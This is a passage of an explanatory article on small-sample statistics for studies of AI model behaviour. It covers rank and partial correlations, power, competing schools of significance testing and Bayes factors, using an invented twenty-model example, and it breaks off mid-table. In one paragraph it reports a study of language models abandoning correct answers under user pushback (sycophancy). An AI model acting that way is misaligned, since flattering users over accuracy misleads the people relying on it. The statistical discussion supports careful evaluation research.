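# Small-sample statistics in experiments on AI model behaviour: partial rank correlations, one-sided tests and non-significant trends

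## What an experiment with about twenty units can measure

Small-sample statistics covers methods for drawing conclusions from few observations, where approximations that work well with thousands of data points become unreliable and chance alone can produce a large-looking effect. Research on the behaviour of AI models needs these methods more often than the amount of data suggests, because a team may collect tens of thousands of answers from language models and still have only about twenty things to compare, such as twenty models or twenty concepts. Each thing the analysis counts once is a unit, and n is the number of units. Only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics, according to an earlier survey cited in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026).

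In an invented experiment on 20 language models, researchers compute an internal signal X from each model's activations (the numbers inside the network while it runs) and count how often the model shows some behaviour Y on a set of test prompts. Models with more X tend to show more Y. Spearman's ρ, a correlation computed on ranks that runs from −1 to 1, is 0.55. The two-sided p-value, which counts correlations in either direction as evidence, is about 0.012. But larger models may have more of both, so model size Z is a possible confound, a third variable that could produce the association by itself. When the researchers adjust for size, the correlation drops to 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.70. The two-sided p-value rises to about 0.13, and the one-sided p-value, which counts only positive correlations as evidence, is about 0.065.

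This is an ordinary design. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026), for instance, correlates internal measures with a performance score across models and then controls for parameter count. Before the researchers in the example claim either that X goes with Y regardless of model size or that size explains the association, they need to know what twenty models could have shown.

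### Ranks and Spearman's ρ

To compute Spearman's ρ, one sorts the units on each variable, replaces every measurement by its place in the order, and computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation on those places. Units with equal values share the average of the places they would have taken, which *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) calls midranks. Five models with invented scores are enough to do it by hand:

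| Model | X | Y | Rank of X | Rank of Y | Difference d | d² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.12 | 4% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.35 | 9% | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 0.41 | 7% | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.58 | 31% | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 2.90 | 22% | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The mean rank is 3. Subtracting it from each rank gives −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 for X and −2, 0, −1, 2, 1 for Y. The products of these pairs sum to 8, and the squares sum to 10 for each variable, so ρ = 8/√(10 × 10) = 0.8. When there are no ties, a shortcut gives the same answer: ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

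Model E shows why researchers with few units like ranks. Its signal of 2.90 is five times the next highest, and the Pearson correlation on the raw scores is only 0.47. If E had scored 0.60, still the highest of the five, the Pearson correlation would have been 0.85. Spearman's ρ is 0.8 in both cases because the order is the same. Any transformation that keeps the order also keeps ρ the same, so researchers can rank either the number of parameters or its logarithm. However, ρ measures only how consistently Y rises with X, so a steep rise and a barely visible one can have the same ρ.

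### The p-value, the interval and power

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, which here is that the true correlation is zero. The true correlation is the one in a wider population of models, real or imagined, from which the tested models are treated as a sample. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold.

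With five models, the p-value for a correlation of 0.8 can be found by counting. If X is unrelated to Y, all 120 possible orders of the Y ranks are equally likely. One of them gives ρ = 1, four give 0.9 and three give 0.8, so the one-sided p-value, the chance of 0.8 or more, is 8/120, or 0.067. Another eight orders give −0.8 or less, which makes the two-sided p-value 16/120, or 0.13. The adjusted correlation of 0.36 across twenty models in the example has almost exactly the same p-values, so by this measure it is about as surprising as 0.8 across five.

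A p-value is calculated by assuming that X and Y are unrelated, so a p-value of 0.13 does not mean there is a 13% chance that they are unrelated.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. People often read it as a 95% probability that the true value lies in the interval they computed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that this reading fits a Bayesian credible interval. A credible interval requires a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value was before the data.

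The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation r uses Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which makes the estimate's distribution roughly normal. The standard error of z (the typical distance between estimate and truth) is about 1/√(n − 3 − k), where k is the number of control variables. In the example, r = 0.36 gives z = 0.377. With 20 models and one control, the standard error is 1/√16 = 0.25, so the interval for z is 0.377 ± 1.96 × 0.25, or −0.113 to 0.867. Transforming back gives an interval for r of −0.11 to 0.70. The same method gives an interval of 0.14 to 0.80 for the unadjusted correlation of 0.55.

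A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis of no association when the matching 95% interval excludes zero, apart from small differences between approximations. The interval also shows how precise the estimate is, which the p-value alone does not. A p-value of 0.13 could come from a precise estimate close to zero or an imprecise one far from it. Here the interval runs from −0.11 to 0.70, so the estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with both no association and a very strong one.

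Power is the probability that a test reaches significance if an effect of a stated size exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. Power depends on the assumed effect size, so a claim that an experiment had high power is meaningful only if it specifies the size of the correlation to be detected.

### Prompts per model and number of models

If each of twenty models answers 400 prompts, the experiment collects 8,000 answers, but a correlation across the models still has a sample size of 20. Adding prompts makes each model's score more precise, which helps because noisy scores tend to weaken a correlation. For example, if a model shows behaviour Y on 20% of its 400 prompts, the standard error of that rate is √(0.2 × 0.8/400), or 2 percentage points. With 1,600 prompts, it would be 1 point.

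Most published advice concerns the precision of the single score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, laid out the standard approach for language model evaluations: treat the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. Five recommendations follow from it. Researchers should

- compute standard errors from the central limit theorem, by which the mean of many independent scores is approximately normal;
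- use clustered standard errors when questions come in related groups, such as several questions on one passage;
- reduce noise by sampling several answers per question, or by using the model's probabilities for the next token in place of a sampled answer;
- compare two models through their differences on each question, since both find many of the same questions hard;
- calculate power, to find out whether the test can settle the question at all.

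The standard error can be much too small if an analysis ignores how questions are grouped. On the reading-comprehension test DROP, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points but the simple formula gave 0.44, so an analyst who used the simple formula would have thought the score three times as precise as it was. In Miller's power example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models with 80% power takes about 969 independent questions under plausible assumptions.

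In a study of twenty models, adding prompts can't remove the uncertainty that comes from which models happened to be included. Miller's calculation on repeated answers shows a similar limit for test questions. In an example with right-or-wrong scores and questions of evenly spread difficulty, sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the final score by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. Sampling more answers can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from which questions happened to be in the test.

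Bowyer and colleagues disputed the first of Miller's recommendations because the central limit theorem applies to large samples, and many specialised tests have only tens of questions. They simulated 80,000 sets of test results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, where they knew the model's true accuracy, and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. At every confidence level, intervals from the central limit theorem contained the true accuracy less often than they should have. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data with replacement, also did badly. For a single model's accuracy, a simple Bayesian interval and the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927 that is available in standard software, both stayed close to their stated coverage.

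The central limit formula fails most visibly when a behaviour is rare. If a model shows the behaviour on 0 of 20 prompts, the formula gives a standard error of zero and a confidence interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the behaviour never occurs. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0% to about 16%.

Newer simulations refine this advice without overturning it. Arawjo covers tests of 15 to 100 items and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals in that range. In comparisons of two models on the same pass-or-fail questions, Bonett and Price's adjusted interval had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method Bowyer and colleagues recommend. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items, a cutoff that is partly a matter of judgement.

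More trials per model make each model's score more precise, but a claim across models also depends on the number of models. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, collected 4,800 judgments from six language models on whether hotel reviews were genuine, with and without a user pushing back. Each model judged 200 reviews under four conditions, which was enough to detect moderate changes within a model. Jittham also tested whether models that call most reviews genuine to begin with are less prone to abandoning a correct answer under pressure. Across the six models, the correlation was −0.16, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.85 to 0.70. Jittham rightly calls this inconclusive, since the interval includes strong correlations in both directions.

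It is better to work out the limits set by both the number of models and the number of test items. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) tests 79 models on the same 80 items and reports separate simulations for correlations across models and for differences between models on the items. The study could detect moderate to large correlations, but not small associations that remained after adjustment or differences between models with nearly equal scores.

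One could object that twenty models may be all the models anyone cares about, in which case there is nothing to infer: the correlation among them is 0.55, give or take the noise in the scores. That is a coherent position, but it gives up the general claim. The US standards agency NIST draws the same line for questions in its report AI 800-3 (2026), which separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. A sentence such as "X goes with Y in language models" is about the wider universe, and with very few models there is no getting there. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises that results from fewer than about five independent models count as descriptive and should not extend to untested models. (The word "independent" matters as well, since models from one developer may behave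 almost like copies of each other.)

### What twenty models can detect

Printed tables list the smallest ρ that reaches significance at each n. At n = 20, the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs* gives 0.447 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.380 for a one-sided test. The University of Washington's *Critical values for Spearman's rank correlation coefficient* gives 0.450 and 0.377. These small differences don't matter, but York's column headings give one-sided levels and Washington's give two-sided levels. A reader who looks under "0.05" for a two-sided test will find the correct value, 0.450, in Washington's table but the one-sided value, 0.380, in York's.

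With five models, a correlation must reach 0.900 to be significant in a one-sided test and 1.000 in a two-sided test, so the 0.8 calculated above fails both. Adjusting for a control variable has roughly the same effect as removing one unit. For the adjusted correlation among twenty models, this raises the limits slightly, to about 0.39 (one-sided) and 0.46 (two-sided), and the observed 0.36 is below both.

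These limits apply to the estimated correlation. The true correlation has to be a good deal larger to be detected reliably, because estimates scatter around the true value. If the true correlation were exactly 0.46, about half of all such experiments would give an estimate below that limit and fail to detect it.

The power calculation uses Fisher's z again. *T-FIX* (2025), a benchmark for explanations written by language models, gives the formula, which for a positive correlation comes to power ≈ 1 − Φ(1.96 − z/SE). Here z is the transformed true correlation, SE the standard error and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Take a true correlation of 0.6 with twenty models and one control. Then z = 0.693, and dividing by 0.25 gives 2.77. Since 1.96 − 2.77 = −0.81 and Φ(−0.81) = 0.21, the power is 0.79. So 80% power in a two-sided test requires a true adjusted correlation of about 0.60. (A one-sided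 test lowers that figure somewhat.)

The same arithmetic gives the other rows below. The last column is the average estimate among experiments that reach significance in the right direction.

| True adjusted correlation | Power, n = 20, two-sided 5% | Average significant estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
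| 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

The values in the power column are, if anything, slightly too high, because the formula is for Pearson correlations and converting data to ranks loses some information. *STAMP* (2026), which includes 27 image models, used simulation to estimate the power of a two-sided Spearman test at about 0.68 for a true correlation of 0.5 and 0.97 for 0.7. For 27 models and no control variable, the formula gives 0.77 and 0.99.

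Power increases slowly with the number of units. With the 100 examples per task in *T-FIX*, a test has 86% power to detect a true correlation of 0.3, compared with 24% in the example. Jittham calculates that detecting a simple correlation of 0.5 with 80% power takes about 29 models. If the true adjusted correlation in the example were 0.36, as observed, the researchers would have needed about 60 models for an 80% chance of a significant two-sided result. If it were 0.3, they would have needed about 86, and few research groups can find that many language models that differ in interesting ways.

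Low power makes real effects easy to miss, and it also makes the effects that reach significance look larger than they are. Suppose the true adjusted correlation is 0.3. An estimate has to reach about 0.46 to be significant, so every significant positive estimate is at least one and a half times the true value. The significant estimates average 0.56, nearly twice the true correlation, because that average leaves out the 76% of experiments whose estimates were too low to be significant.

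The size of a significant estimate is also a poor guide to the size of the true correlation. As the true correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the average significant estimate rises only from 0.54 to 0.60. The unadjusted correlation of 0.55 in the example (p = 0.012) falls within this range. Without a control variable, a true correlation of 0.3 among twenty models would also produce significant estimates that average about 0.55.

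Selecting only significant results causes the exaggeration. Across all experiments on a true correlation of 0.3, significant or not, the estimates average close to 0.3. If a team would have published its estimate whatever the p-value, the estimate is therefore not exaggerated on average, though any single one may be far off. A reader who sees only the correlations that passed the test sees estimates that are too large on average, and usually cannot tell how many did not pass.

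## The main views on how to judge a small experiment

Statisticians can agree on every number in the example and still disagree about what the researchers may conclude. Across the twenty models, the adjusted correlation between the internal signal X and the behaviour Y is 0.36, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.70 and a p-value of 0.13 (two-sided) or 0.065 (one-sided). Advocates of error control ask whether the result passed a test that the researchers fixed in advance. Advocates of estimation would report the numbers without declaring the result significant or non-significant. Bayesians would compare how well rival hypotheses predicted the result. Some researchers who can collect data easily would collect more instead of debating this result.

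### Fisher against Neyman and Pearson

The dispute between error control and estimation is about as old as significance testing. In 1925 the statistician Ronald Fisher published a manual for research workers that made 5% the usual threshold. Hurlbert and Lombardi (2009), in *Final collapse of the Neyman-Pearson decision theoretic framework*, trace the use of this threshold partly to copyright. Karl Pearson had refused Fisher permission to reprint a full table of chi-squared probabilities, so Fisher printed the values that a test statistic must reach for a few chosen p-values. Readers could easily see whether a result passed 5%, but they could not look up its exact p-value.

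Fisher treated a significance test as a way to weigh evidence. *Tests of statistical significance made sound* (2016) explains that Fisher saw an experiment as a chance to disprove the null hypothesis, with the p-value measuring the evidence against it. He specified no alternative hypothesis and held that researchers could never accept the null hypothesis, so he had no use for statistical power.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed a different framework in 1933, in which a researcher states an alternative hypothesis and fixes a threshold, α, before seeing the data. α is the type I error rate, the rate at which the test rejects true null hypotheses. A type II error is a failure to detect a real effect, and is less likely when the test has more power. The result of the test depends only on whether the p-value falls below α.

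Fisher and Neyman argued for decades, rarely politely. After Fisher attacked Neyman and Pearson's framework in 1955, Neyman (1956) noted that Fisher had named him more often than anyone else, with "the more expressive invectives". One substantive disagreement was over whether researchers could accept the null hypothesis after a high p-value. Neyman and Pearson's framework allowed this, but Fisher considered it a textbook fallacy. They disagreed less in practice. Fisher wrote in 1956 that no scientist keeps the same significance level from year to year, and in 1977 Neyman described a p-value of 0.09 from research on cloud seeding as "approximately significant".

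Textbooks later merged Fisher's approach with Neyman and Pearson's. Many researchers now fix a 5% threshold, as Neyman and Pearson advised, and then read the p-value as a measure of evidence, as Fisher did. This works well enough when the p-value is 0.001 or 0.6. At 0.065 the two practices conflict, because the result fails the test but is only slightly weaker evidence than one that just passes.

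### Error control

Neyman and Pearson wanted rules of behaviour that would keep researchers from being wrong too often in the long run. They did not hope to learn whether any particular hypothesis was true. Daniël Lakens is probably the best-known defender of this position among today's psychologists. In *Error control*, a chapter of an online textbook, he describes the aim as making claims while limiting "how often you will make a fool of yourself".

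The case for error control starts from the fact that other people build on scientists' claims. Lakens points out that scientists would be wrong half the time if they decided what to claim by flipping a coin. A test with a fixed threshold limits how many wrong claims a research community makes, without requiring anyone to trust anyone else's prior beliefs.

Researchers have to fix the hypothesis, the direction, the threshold and the set of tests before they see the data. Someone who tries several analyses and keeps the best one has an error rate well above 5%, and data can usually be analysed in many ways. Lakens cites a review of 130 publications that scored the same laboratory measure of aggression in 157 different ways. Advocates of error control therefore favour preregistration, in which researchers deposit a dated plan before they collect data so that readers can compare it with the analysis.

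Power affects how informative a test result is. Lakens works through the case of 200 studies with 80% power, where a real effect exists in half of them. The last column below uses 24%, the power in the example if the true adjusted correlation is 0.3.

| Outcome in 200 studies | 80% power | 24% power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real effect, significant | 80 | 24 |
| Real effect, not significant | 20 | 76 |
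| No effect, significant | 5 | 5 |
| No effect, not significant | 95 | 95 |

In both columns, the threshold limits false claims to 5 of the 100 studies without an effect. However, false claims make up 5 of the 29 significant results (17%) when power is low, compared with 5 of 85 (6%) when it is high. The non-significant results differ even more. With 24% power, 76 of the 171 (44%) come from studies of a real effect. The chance of a real effect was 50% before the experiment, so a non-significant result barely changes it, which is a good reason for the rule that researchers should claim nothing after one.

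Suppose the researchers in the example registered a one-sided test of the adjusted correlation at the 5% level. Their p-value of 0.065 is above that threshold, so they cannot claim that X goes with Y regardless of model size. They also cannot claim that size explains the association. A two-sided test would have given an even higher p-value. The unadjusted correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.012) supports the claim that X and Y go together across models, if they planned that test too, but it doesn't show whether size is the reason.

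The researchers could have used a 10% threshold if they had chosen it beforehand. Lakens (2024), in *How were we supposed to move beyond p < .05*, favours setting error rates by weighing how harmful each of the two kinds of error would be, but concedes that researchers mostly can't quantify this. If a team raises its threshold to 10% after getting a p-value of 0.065, its error rate is unknown, because it might well have raised the threshold to 15% after getting 0.12.

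Error control doesn't measure how strong the evidence is in a particular experiment. It guarantees error rates only over the long run, and a p-value of 0.065 leads to the same decision as a p-value of 0.9. Hurlbert and Lombardi think this makes the framework suitable for industrial quality control, where a factory must either ship a batch or scrap it, but unsuitable for research.

### Estimation without a verdict

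Hurlbert and Lombardi, both biologists, call their alternative neoFisherian. Researchers who follow it don't set an α or describe results as "significant" or "non-significant". They report the exact p-value and the effect size, and when the p-value is high they just suspend judgement. They can conclude that an effect seems positive, that it seems negative, or that its direction is unclear from the data. Hurlbert and Lombardi want researchers to state these conclusions more or less firmly, as people do with other kinds of evidence.

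The main argument for dropping the significance threshold is that the strength of the evidence doesn't change abruptly at p = 0.05. Hurlbert and Lombardi quote the statistician Douglas Altman, who thought it ridiculous to interpret a study differently because its p-value was 0.055 and not 0.045. They also consider two researchers who both obtain a p-value of 0.07, one with α set at 0.05 and the other at 0.10. The two would describe identical data in opposite terms, whereas without a threshold they would probably write something similar.

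Hurlbert and Lombardi also use an example to show that a high p-value is not evidence for the null hypothesis. They invent two groups with three measurements each and test the hypotheses that the group means are equal, that the first is one unit higher, and that it is one unit lower. All three p-values exceed 0.5. If a high p-value supported the hypothesis under test, the same data would support three contradictory hypotheses.

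The same exercise is informative for the adjusted correlation of 0.36. A researcher can test any assumed true correlation, not just zero, by measuring how far it lies from the estimate on Fisher's z scale:

| Assumed true correlation | Two-sided p-value |
| --- | --- |
| −0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.49 |
| 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 |

A true correlation of 0.64 fits the data as well as a true correlation of zero, and 0.5 fits considerably better than either. Reading "p = 0.13" as "no association once we adjust for size" therefore means choosing one of the worse-fitting values in the interval. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland, whom Lakens quotes, recommends calculating p-values for important alternatives in this way.

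Greenland belongs to a broader group that wants to retire statistical significance. In a 2019 comment in *Nature*, Valentin Amrhein, Greenland and Blake McShane asked researchers to stop sorting results into significant and non-significant and to discuss the whole interval. Hurlbert and Lombardi find intervals useful but often unnecessary. For the example, the group would report the estimate and the exact p-value, and most would add the interval. They would explain that the data fit values from slightly negative to strongly positive, with moderate positive values fitting best, without saying whether the prediction succeeded.

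Lakens objects that scientists need to make yes-or-no claims at some point. He read all 43 articles in a 2019 special issue on moving beyond the 5% threshold and found that the most common proposal kept such claims but tested against a range of effects that matter in practice instead of exactly zero. By his count, seven articles recommend this or something close to it. He also cites one article in the issue as evidence that researchers claim more than their data warrant without error control.

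Lakens argued that the title of McShane and colleagues' article "Abandon Statistical Significance" is misleading because its proposals would still lead to yes-or-no decisions based on p-values or something comparable. The statistician Andrew Gelman, a co-author, replied that the title was accurate. The article recommends deciding by expected costs and benefits rather than by a threshold applied to the data alone. Both sides agree that people must make decisions, but they disagree about whether "our prediction held" is a decision to be made by a fixed rule from one experiment.

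With twenty models, the estimation advocates describe the result better. But their approach also allows "a moderate positive correlation, as predicted", which reports the estimate without a verdict and which many readers will take as a claim. Reporting the interval prominently helps, but authors can still write their discussion around the estimate of 0.36.

### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Multiplying the odds on a hypothesis before the experiment by the Bayes factor gives the odds after it. Kucharský, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2026) argue in *Analytic posterior distribution and bayes factor for pearson partial correlations* that Bayes factors matter particularly for adjusted correlations, because researchers who control for a confound often hope to show that no correlation remains. Even a high p-value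 can't support that conclusion.

They illustrate this with a visual search experiment on 40 people. Two measures of search correlated at 0.51, and the data were about 46 times more probable if there was some correlation than if there was none. After adjustment for age, the correlation fell to 0.01, and the data were about 5 times more probable if there was no correlation, a Bayes factor that counts as moderate evidence that no association remained.

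In the example, the estimate on Fisher's z scale is 0.377, with a standard error of 0.25. To assess a possible true correlation, we convert it to z and draw a normal curve centred on it with a standard deviation of 0.25. The height of the curve at 0.377 measures how well that true correlation predicted the estimate. For a true correlation of zero, the height is 0.51.

"Some correlation" covers many values, so a Bayesian has to state how plausible each one was before seeing the data. A uniform prior treats all correlations from −1 to 1 as equally plausible. The height is 1.60 for a true correlation of 0.36, 0.23 for 0.7, 0.04 for −0.3 and practically zero for 0.9. Its average over the whole range is 0.42. Dividing this by 0.51, the height for no correlation, gives a Bayes factor of about 0.8 for some correlation against none, which slightly favours no correlation.

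If the researchers' theory allows only positive correlations, they average the height only between 0 and 1. That average is 0.77, so the Bayes factor becomes 0.77/0.51, or about 1.5, which slightly favours a correlation. *Bayes factor testing of equality and order constraints on measures of association* (2018) explains that halving the range doubles the prior density on what remains, since the total must still be one. In this example, the density moves away from negative correlations, which predicted the data badly.

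Neither Bayes factor should change anyone's view much. Starting from even odds, a Bayes factor of 0.8 lowers the probability that there is any correlation to about 45%, and one of 1.5 raises the probability that there is a positive correlation to about 60%.

The choice of prior goes beyond direction. Kucharský and colleagues derive an exact formula that needs only the partial correlation, the number of units and the number of control variables. For the example it gives 0.83 with a uniform prior, against 0.82 from the Fisher z calculation. It also lets the researcher choose how tightly the prior clusters around zero. The table applies their four settings to the example. (The last column combines the formula with an approximation for the positive half.)

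| Prior on the correlation | Standard deviation of the prior | Some correlation against none | Positive correlation against none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most weight near −1 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 1.1 |
| Uniform | 0.58 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| Mostly small to moderate | 0.30 | 1.27 | 2.2 |
| Mostly small | 0.16 | 1.20 | 1.9 |

A wide prior predicts the data poorly because it puts much of its weight on very strong correlations, which the estimate of 0.36 nearly rules out. With a very narrow prior, the alternative predicts nearly the same data as the null hypothesis, so the Bayes factor moves back towards 1. Datta (2025), in *Bayes Factor Functions for Testing Partial Correlation Coefficients*, discusses an extreme case called Bartlett's paradox, in which someone tries to be neutral by making the prior on a regression coefficient wider and wider. The Bayes factor then shrinks to zero, favouring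 the null hypothesis whatever the data are. Datta proposes reporting the Bayes factor as a curve over a range of assumed effect sizes, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the effect size assumed.

In the example, the choice of prior affects which hypothesis the evidence favours, but the evidence is weak either way. The largest Bayes factor that any prior can give in favour of a correlation is 1.60/0.51, or 3.1, and that requires a prior with all its weight on a true correlation of exactly 0.36. Evidence for no correlation is also limited. If the adjusted correlation among the twenty models had been exactly zero, the uniform prior would have given odds of only 3.5 to 1 in favour of no correlation.

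The data are more informative about the correlation's direction. With a uniform prior, they are about 12 times more probable if the true correlation is positive than if it is negative. Bartlett's paradox doesn't affect this comparison, because widening the prior weakens both hypotheses alike. So a Bayesian could fairly conclude that a negative correlation is unlikely, but that the data provide almost no evidence about whether there is a correlation.

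Bayes factors also tend to indicate weaker evidence than p-values for the same data. The unadjusted correlation of 0.55 has a p-value of 0.012, but its Bayes factor with a uniform prior is only a little over 5. *What Determines the Price of LEGO Sets*, a Bayesian Spectacles blog post by Kucharský, Wagenmakers and others, reports a larger gap. Among about 400 LEGO sets, the rank correlation between price and recommended age was −0.13 after adjustment for weight and number of pieces. The p-value was 0.009, but the Bayes factor was 1.86, and it ranged from about 1 to 7 depending on the width of the prior.

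For that analysis they converted the data to ranks and then applied the formula for ordinary partial correlations, which is an approximation. The figures above use the same method. In *Bayesian Latent-Normal Inference for the Rank Sum Test, the Signed Rank Test*, van Doorn, Ly and colleagues (2017) explain that ranks alone have no explicit likelihood, meaning no formula for how probable the data are given a true correlation. They therefore assume that normally distributed variables lie behind the ranks and estimate the correlation between those variables.

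Critics object that default priors are a convention too. For the age-adjusted correlation in the visual search experiment, earlier Bayesian methods gave odds of 7.7 to 1 and 2.0 to 1 in favour of no correlation, while Kucharský and colleagues obtained 5.0 to 1. Lakens adds that researchers already widely misuse Bayes factors, and that anyone who wants to replace p-values with them should expect the same problems on a larger scale. A team that chooses its prior after seeing the data can pick the one that gives the result it prefers, much as it can with p-values. With twenty models and an estimate of 0.36, the team would gain little by doing this, since every row of the table is inconclusive.

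### Collecting more data

Paul Bogdan, a neuroscientist who has also worked on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), gives interpretability researchers simpler advice. Because their data usually cost little, they should collect more when a p-value falls between 0.01 and 0.05, and aim for a p-value below 0.001. The result in the example is weaker than that, so on this view the experiment is unfinished.

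Bogdan's evidence comes from the replication crisis in psychology. The figures are from *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021), which pooled 103 findings from four large replication projects covering psychology, experimental economics and other social science. Studies with main p-values of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time, compared with 28% for those with p-values between 0.005 and 0.05. Some of the failures may have occurred because the replication samples were too small, since two of the projects chose their sample sizes to detect the original effect, which was often an overestimate. Still, the gap is large, and it was in the same direction in all four projects.

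When studies have 80% power, only about 26% of significant p-values fall between 0.01 and 0.05, and nearly 40% fall below 0.001. If most significant results in a research area have p-values like 0.03, researchers are therefore running studies with low power, selecting their results, or both.

In a study of twenty models, low power is enough to explain a significant p-value between 0.01 and 0.05. If the true adjusted correlation is 0.3, about 60% of significant p-values fall in that range even when the researchers do everything right. Bogdan's own survey of about 240,000 psychology articles, *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed* (2025), contains a similar warning. It finds that researchers at the highest-ranked universities tend to publish the weakest p-values, and that their preference for laborious, expensive and subtle topics accounts for about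 two thirds of that association. In *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, an Association for Psychological Science article for a wider audience, Bogdan gives the example of memory research. Its samples stay small because it needs many trials and often a second session on another day, but few people would conclude that psychologists should study memory less.

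Studies of correlations across language models resemble memory research more than interpretability work with plentiful data, because their samples are hard to enlarge. A team studying 20 models can run another thousand prompts overnight, but n stays at 20. To add models, it has to wait for developers to release them, and many will be closely related to models already in the sample. Interpretability data can also be scarce. Bogdan describes an analysis of only 20 model responses, because measuring each one took so much computing.

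Suppose the researchers find twenty more models and the adjusted correlation stays at 0.36. The standard error on the z scale falls from 0.25 to 0.17, and the two-sided p-value to 0.024. The Bayes factor with a uniform prior rises only to 2.3, or to about 4.6 if the prior allows only positive correlations. If the correlation among all forty models drops to 0.2, the p-value is 0.22. More data would improve the experiment either way, but doubling the number of models might not settle the question.

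Advocates of error control would want to know when the researchers decided to add those models. If a team tests at the 5% level, adds data only when the result isn't significant, and tests again, it gets a second chance at a false positive. With two equally spaced tests, the false positive rate is about 8%, and with five it is about 14%. Lakens points out that researchers may still look at the data early. In sequential analysis, which is common in medical trials, they plan the looks and use a stricter threshold at each. For two looks, a threshold of about 2.9% each time keeps the overall rate at 5%. Bogdan also recommends strict thresholds for repeated testing, and a threshold of 1% is enough for up to about ten looks. The researchers in the example planned no second look and have already tested at the full 5% level, so the cleanest course is to test the new models separately, as a replication.

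### Direction, number of tests and near misses

These views largely agree about the example. Under any of them, the researchers cannot claim that X goes with Y regardless of model size, or that size explains the association. The views differ on how to treat direction, other tests and results close to a threshold.

Testing only in the predicted direction halves the p-value, from 0.13 to 0.065, and nearly doubles the Bayes factor. The error-control view allows a one-sided test if researchers committed to the direction beforehand. Bayesians include the direction in the prior and should explain why. Hurlbert and Lombardi think one-sided tests are almost never appropriate in research.

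The number of tests matters most under error control, since each additional test is another chance of a wrong claim. Lakens (2016), replying to opponents of corrections, says that correcting for every test researchers run in their lives would make sense only if all those tests served a single claim about a single theory. For a Bayesian, testing other signals doesn't change the Bayes factor for X, but it may affect the prior odds. If the researchers tried ten signals and expected one of them to matter, the prior odds on X were 1 to 9, and a Bayes factor of 1.5 raises its probability from 10% to only 14%. Researchers who report estimates without verdicts have no error rate to correct, but they still need to report all ten estimates, because the largest is likely to be an overestimate.

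The views differ most over a near miss. If the adjusted correlation had been 0.40 instead of 0.36, the one-sided p-value would have been 0.045, and a preregistered test would have allowed the researchers to make their claim. The Bayes factor for a positive correlation would have risen from 1.5 to 2.0, and the lower end of the interval would have risen from −0.11 to −0.07. Bayesians and advocates of estimation rightly see almost the same evidence in both cases. Defenders of error control can agree, because the threshold exists to limit how often people make wrong claims. It can do that only if researchers respect it even when they narrowly miss it.

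## Whether a partial rank correlation removes a confound

In the example, adjusting for model size lowers the correlation between the internal signal X and the behaviour Y from 0.55 to 0.36. The adjustment removes only the part of each variable's ranks that a straight-line fit to the ranks of the measured control can predict. Any other effect of size on X and Y remains, so the common description of this step as removing the effect of size overstates what it does. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* uses almost those words about parameter count.

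### Two ways to get 0.36

The first way needs only the three pairwise rank correlations. In the example, X correlates with Y at 0.55 and with size at 0.60, and Y correlates with size at 0.50. The partial rank correlation is

(ρXY − ρXZ × ρYZ) / √((1 − ρXZ²)(1 − ρYZ²)) = (0.55 − 0.60 × 0.50) / √(0.64 × 0.75) = 0.25/0.693 = 0.36.

The product 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 is the correlation that X and Y would have if size were the only thing connecting them and all the relationships were straight lines. The formula subtracts this from the observed 0.55, then divides by 0.693 because removing the size-related parts leaves only 64% of the variance in X's ranks and 75% of the variance in Y's.

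The second way is to regress the ranks of X on the ranks of size, do the same for Y, and correlate what is left over. In the five models from the earlier calculation, with invented sizes, the X ranks correlate with the size ranks at 0.8 and the Y ranks correlate with them at 0.7. Model A is second smallest, so its predicted X rank is 3 − 0.8 = 2.2. Its actual X rank is 1, which leaves a residual of −1.2.

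| Model | Rank of X | Rank of Y | Rank of size | X residual | Y residual | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
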